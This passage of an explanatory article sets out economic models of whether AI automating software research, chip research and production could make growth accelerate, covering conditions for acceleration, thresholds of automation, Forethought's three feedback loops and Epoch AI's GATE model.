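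Two fields can accelerate together even if neither could do so alone. Suppose AI does all the research in both, λ is 0.6 and β is 1, so r is 0.6 in each. If only one field improves, each doubling of its technology takes 2^(β − λ), or 1.32, times as long as the last, and progress slows. If both improve at the same pace, AI labour quadruples each time the two technologies double. Each doubling then takes 2^(β − 2λ), or 0.87, times as long as the last, and progress accelerates. Each doubling still makes ideas harder to find by the same factor, but each field now also gains researchers from the other's progress.

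### The condition for explosive growth

The condition comes from tracing the effects of a hypothetical 1% rise in AI labour until they produce more AI labour.

In software research, AI performs a share f_software of the tasks, so research effort rises by f_software percent. In the long run, software efficiency rises by r times that amount. The same reasoning applies to chip research, with its own automated share and r.

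General research raises productivity in the rest of the economy, which increases output. Some of the extra output is invested in machines and buildings, which increase output again. Once this capital has caught up, the total rise in output equals the productivity gain divided by labour's share of income. If labour's share is 60%, a 1% gain in productivity eventually raises output by about 1.7%.

AI also does part of the work of producing goods and services. Here 1% more AI labour raises output by f_production percent, again once capital has adjusted. Spending on chips rises in proportion to output.

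Growth accelerates if these effects together raise AI labour by more than the original 1%:

f_software · r_software + f_chips · r_chips + f_general · r_general / (labour share) + f_production > 1

In words, the automated share of production, plus each research field's automated share times its r, must exceed one, with the term for general research also divided by the labour share. With the values that Davidson and colleagues use, this becomes

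f_software + 5·f_chips + 0.53·f_general + f_production > 1

The 5 is the historical estimate for chips. The 0.53 corresponds to an economy-wide r of 0.32 and a labour share of 60%.

For more complicated networks, the economists put the strength of every link into a matrix. Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue is greater than one. This eigenvalue measures how strongly the whole network amplifies a small improvement.

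### Thresholds for automation

With these values, chip research alone can sustain acceleration once AI does more than 20% of it, because 5 × 0.2 = 1. If AI does equal shares of chip and software research, the threshold is 1/(1 + 5), or about 17%. If it does the same share of everything, including production, the threshold is 1/7.53, or about 13%. Software research alone reaches the threshold only when AI does all of it, and growth then holds steady rather than accelerating.

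These low thresholds depend mainly on the r for chips. The table repeats the calculation with an r of 3.5 (from the early draft by Bloom and colleagues), 2 (near the bottom of the plausible range for chips today) and 1.

| Where AI does an equal share of the work | r for chips = 5 | 3.5 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software research only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Chip research only | 20% | 29% | 50% | 100% |
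| Chip and software research | 17% | 22% | 33% | 50% |
| All research and production | 13% | 17% | 22% | 28% |

Lowering the r for chips from 5 to 3.5 raises the threshold from 17% to 22%, which makes little practical difference because nobody can measure automation that precisely. But if r were 1, AI would have to do half of all chip and software research, instead of a sixth. With an r of 5, chips account for two-thirds of the total feedback when AI does the same share of everything, so the result depends heavily on one historical estimate. The r for software matters much less. If it were 0.5 instead of 1, the threshold for chips and software together would rise only from 17% to 18%.

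A threshold of 20% is also harder to reach than it sounds, because the r of 5 relates progress to all the inputs to chip research, including equipment. If human thinking makes up about 60% of those inputs, as Forethought assumes, AI has to do a third of the thinking to supply 20% of the total. The threshold would also rise as chips approached their physical limits and r fell.

### A singularity within six years

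Davidson and colleagues also run a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. In it, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in the other sectors. Within six years, the model reaches a singularity, the point at which its equations give an infinite result.

With those shares, the left side of the condition is

1 + (5 × 0.05) + (0.53 × 0.05) + 0.05 ≈ 1.33

Software alone provides just enough feedback to keep growth steady, and the small amount of automation elsewhere makes growth accelerate. If the r for chips were 1, total feedback would still be 1.13. The outcome is more sensitive to the r for software. If that were below about 0.67, growth would not accelerate, even if the r for chips stayed at 5.

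Giving software research an automated share of one assumes that it needs only AI labour. Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI instead gave experimental computing two-thirds of the weight in research effort. If AI labour had only the remaining third, and experimental computing grew only with the stock of chips, the 5% of automation elsewhere would be too little to cause acceleration. Forethought argues that better software reduces the computing needed for each experiment, which would restore some of the lost feedback. The dispute about compute bottlenecks therefore still matters in a model that includes chips.

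The condition determines whether growth accelerates but not how quickly, and the six years depend partly on the initial growth rates. When AI does all software research and software's r is exactly one, better software supplies just enough extra AI labour to offset the growing difficulty of research. The growth rate of software is then proportional to (physical compute)^λ, so it rises only as physical compute grows.

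If computing capacity kept doubling every seven months and λ were one, software progress would be 35 times as fast after three years. It would be only about three times as fast if λ were 0.3, the median Forethought uses for software, or if λ were one but spending on chips stopped growing, so that physical compute rose only 1.49-fold a year. A forecast that starts from recent trends therefore relies on a spending boom that the economy can sustain for only a few more years, unless AI raises output quickly enough to pay for it.

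Halperin has since raised similar doubts in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, written with Cunningham and other economists. They warn that productivity may grow too slowly to support continued investment in AI research, and they expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop. They also point to political obstacles, noting that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

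The same paper questions the model's assumption that software efficiency and compute simply multiply. In an extreme alternative, better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the size of the training run. If training compute stopped growing, AI capabilities would eventually stop improving however good the algorithms became. Progress in chips would then be essential to the software loop, even if software research were completely automated.

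Ord considers a true singularity unlikely, because the time for each trip around the loops probably cannot shrink towards zero. But he adds that the model may understate progress, because it represents AI improvement as an increase in the labour that a given amount of computing provides, while AI researchers could also make their successors more intelligent.

### How fast the human share must shrink

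The condition assumes that each automated share is fixed and that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between tasks is one. If σ is below one, the tasks that people still do become a bottleneck as AI labour grows. Davidson and colleagues find that their result still holds with bottlenecks, as long as AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

With unlimited AI labour and a fixed number of human researchers, each doubling of the ceiling on research effort requires the human share of tasks, 1 − f, to shrink by a factor of 2^(1 − σ). If σ is 0.5, that share has to fall by 29% for each doubling, for example from 10% to 7.1% and then to 5%. If tasks cannot substitute for one another at all, it has to halve each time.

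The human share must shrink at a rate at least (1 − σ) times the growth rate of research effort, which is the same requirement as Tadepalli's capability condition.

If the human share of research work shrinks by a constant percentage each year, research effort can grow exponentially, but its growth rate cannot keep rising. Explosive growth requires automation to keep speeding up too. This is possible if automation depends on AI's capabilities rather than on the passage of time. In Tadepalli's estimates, for instance, each doubling of AI's time horizon removes a fixed fraction of the remaining human work, so faster progress in AI means faster automation.

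If people always have to do some of the tasks, research effort has a permanent ceiling and acceleration must end. This ceiling matters less when r is higher. If σ is 0.5 and AI never takes over 10% of the tasks in a field, research effort can rise at most 100-fold. After that rise, the technology can improve by a factor of 100^r before its growth rate falls back to where it started. This factor is 100 if r is 1 and ten billion if r is 5.

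Conventional chips could not become that much more energy-efficient, because the minimum energy for erasing a bit leaves room for only about 22 doublings, or a four-million-fold gain. If returns are high, physical limits would therefore stop progress in these chips before the tasks still done by humans did, though reversible computers could in principle go further. A permanent human bottleneck is a more serious problem for software, where r is near one.

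Some bottlenecks lie inside the technology. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI system that needs two computing processes, only one of which AI researchers know how to improve. If each process uses half of the computing at the start, making one infinitely efficient only doubles the system's efficiency. Software progress would speed up for a while and then stall until AI researchers could also improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts because AI is likely to be much better at some parts of model development than others, especially where researchers can check the results easily.

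### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate whether the software loop already sustains itself. They measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score, and ask how much research effort has to rise with each additional point.

In the model, r for software is set at one because software efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. Across past AI models, multiplying training compute by e (about 2.7) has added around 6.5 points to the index. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, the loop sustains itself when each extra point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

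For comparison, the economists look at the 16-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and the later Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that a recent Claude model made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

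Dividing the 9% by the 15% gives the software loop a strength of about 0.56 (using the unrounded percentages). A strength of 1 would make it self-sustaining. If 0.56 replaces the software term in the condition above, the other terms have to add up to 0.44. AI would then have to do about 7% of chip research, general research and production if r for chips is 5, or about 17% if it is 1.

If the true productivity gain was only twofold, which is the upper end of what technical workers reported in a METR survey, the software loop has a strength of about 0.28, and the corresponding figures are 11% and 28%.

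These calculations combine two uncertain models, but they show why a weak software loop would not by itself settle whether AI progress will accelerate. They also depend on scarce data. If companies minimise their costs, the automated share of research equals the share of research spending that goes to AI labour, which AI companies do not publish. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues think AI labour is still a small part of research spending, compared with staff and experiments. They also expect the productivity gain from each extra percentage point of automation to be rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate the loop's current strength.

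The wider economy shows even less evidence of a strong economic loop. The paper cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

The loop is easier to see inside AI companies. Their revenue has grown about threefold a year, which helps them buy more chips. But outside investors still provide most of these companies' funding, so spending depends on what investors expect AI to earn as well as on what it earns now.

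### Forethought's three loops

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, divide the feedback into a software loop, a chip technology loop and a chip production loop. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine materials, build more factories and make more chips. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software research first, because it takes place entirely on computers, and chip production last.

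| Loop | Main delays | Chance that the loop alone sustains acceleration | Room for improvement in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | months to train a new model | about 50% | 10^12-fold |
| Chip technology | months to adapt factories and print new chips | about 65% | 10^6-fold |
| Chip production | years to build new factories | about 80% | 10^5-fold with energy captured on Earth |

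The loop with the longest delays has the best chance of accelerating because its returns are the most certain. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so r is about one before any improvement in technology. If the robots also improve their own design, r is above one, unless raw materials become much harder to extract. The production term in the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues behaves similarly, contributing exactly one when automation is complete.

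Forethought adds the r values of the loops, which is the condition above with every automated share set to one. It puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together and about 90% for all three loops. With an r of about 1 for software and 4 for chips, the total would be far above one, so the remaining doubt must be about whether those estimates would hold. The errors may also be related, in which case combining loops gives less protection against them. For example, if greater intelligence turns out to help research very little, all three loops will be weaker than expected.

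The delays make several paths possible. Software might accelerate within months and then slow down after a thousandfold improvement, with chips driving a slower acceleration later. Or neither software nor chip technology might be enough, and AI progress might accelerate only after years of building robots and factories. A large burst of software progress could shorten the later delays and start the hardware loops quickly. All the probabilities leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

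### Letting investment respond

The condition for explosive growth takes the automated shares as given, but in Epoch AI's *GATE* model they depend on investment. An imaginary planner divides output among consumption, chips, research and ordinary capital to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. The computing used for training determines which tasks AI can do, and the remaining computing determines how many AI workers can do them.

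In early results from *GATE*, investment in computing exceeds 10% of world output, about 50 times its level in early 2025. The planner invests long before AI produces much, because the eventual gains from automation are large. Economic growth rises to between 2 and 20 times its recent average of 3% a year. Even with modest returns to hardware and software research, the economy accumulates enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. Heavy investment can therefore make up for a fairly low r, at least in a model that assumes enough computing can automate any task.

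Real investors are unlikely to behave like the planner. Under the model's default settings, the planner immediately devotes 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI. Epoch AI itself calls this result unrealistic. An optional setting makes investors uncertain whether AI will succeed, which can reduce the early spending.

*GATE* also omits progress in technologies other than AI, so it leaves out the feedback from general research and may understate growth. But it lets AI software replace people in every task without robots or other equipment, which makes growth too fast. Epoch AI says the model's results depend on its assumptions and are not the organisation's forecasts. It considers the model most useful for studying general patterns and the numbers much less reliable.
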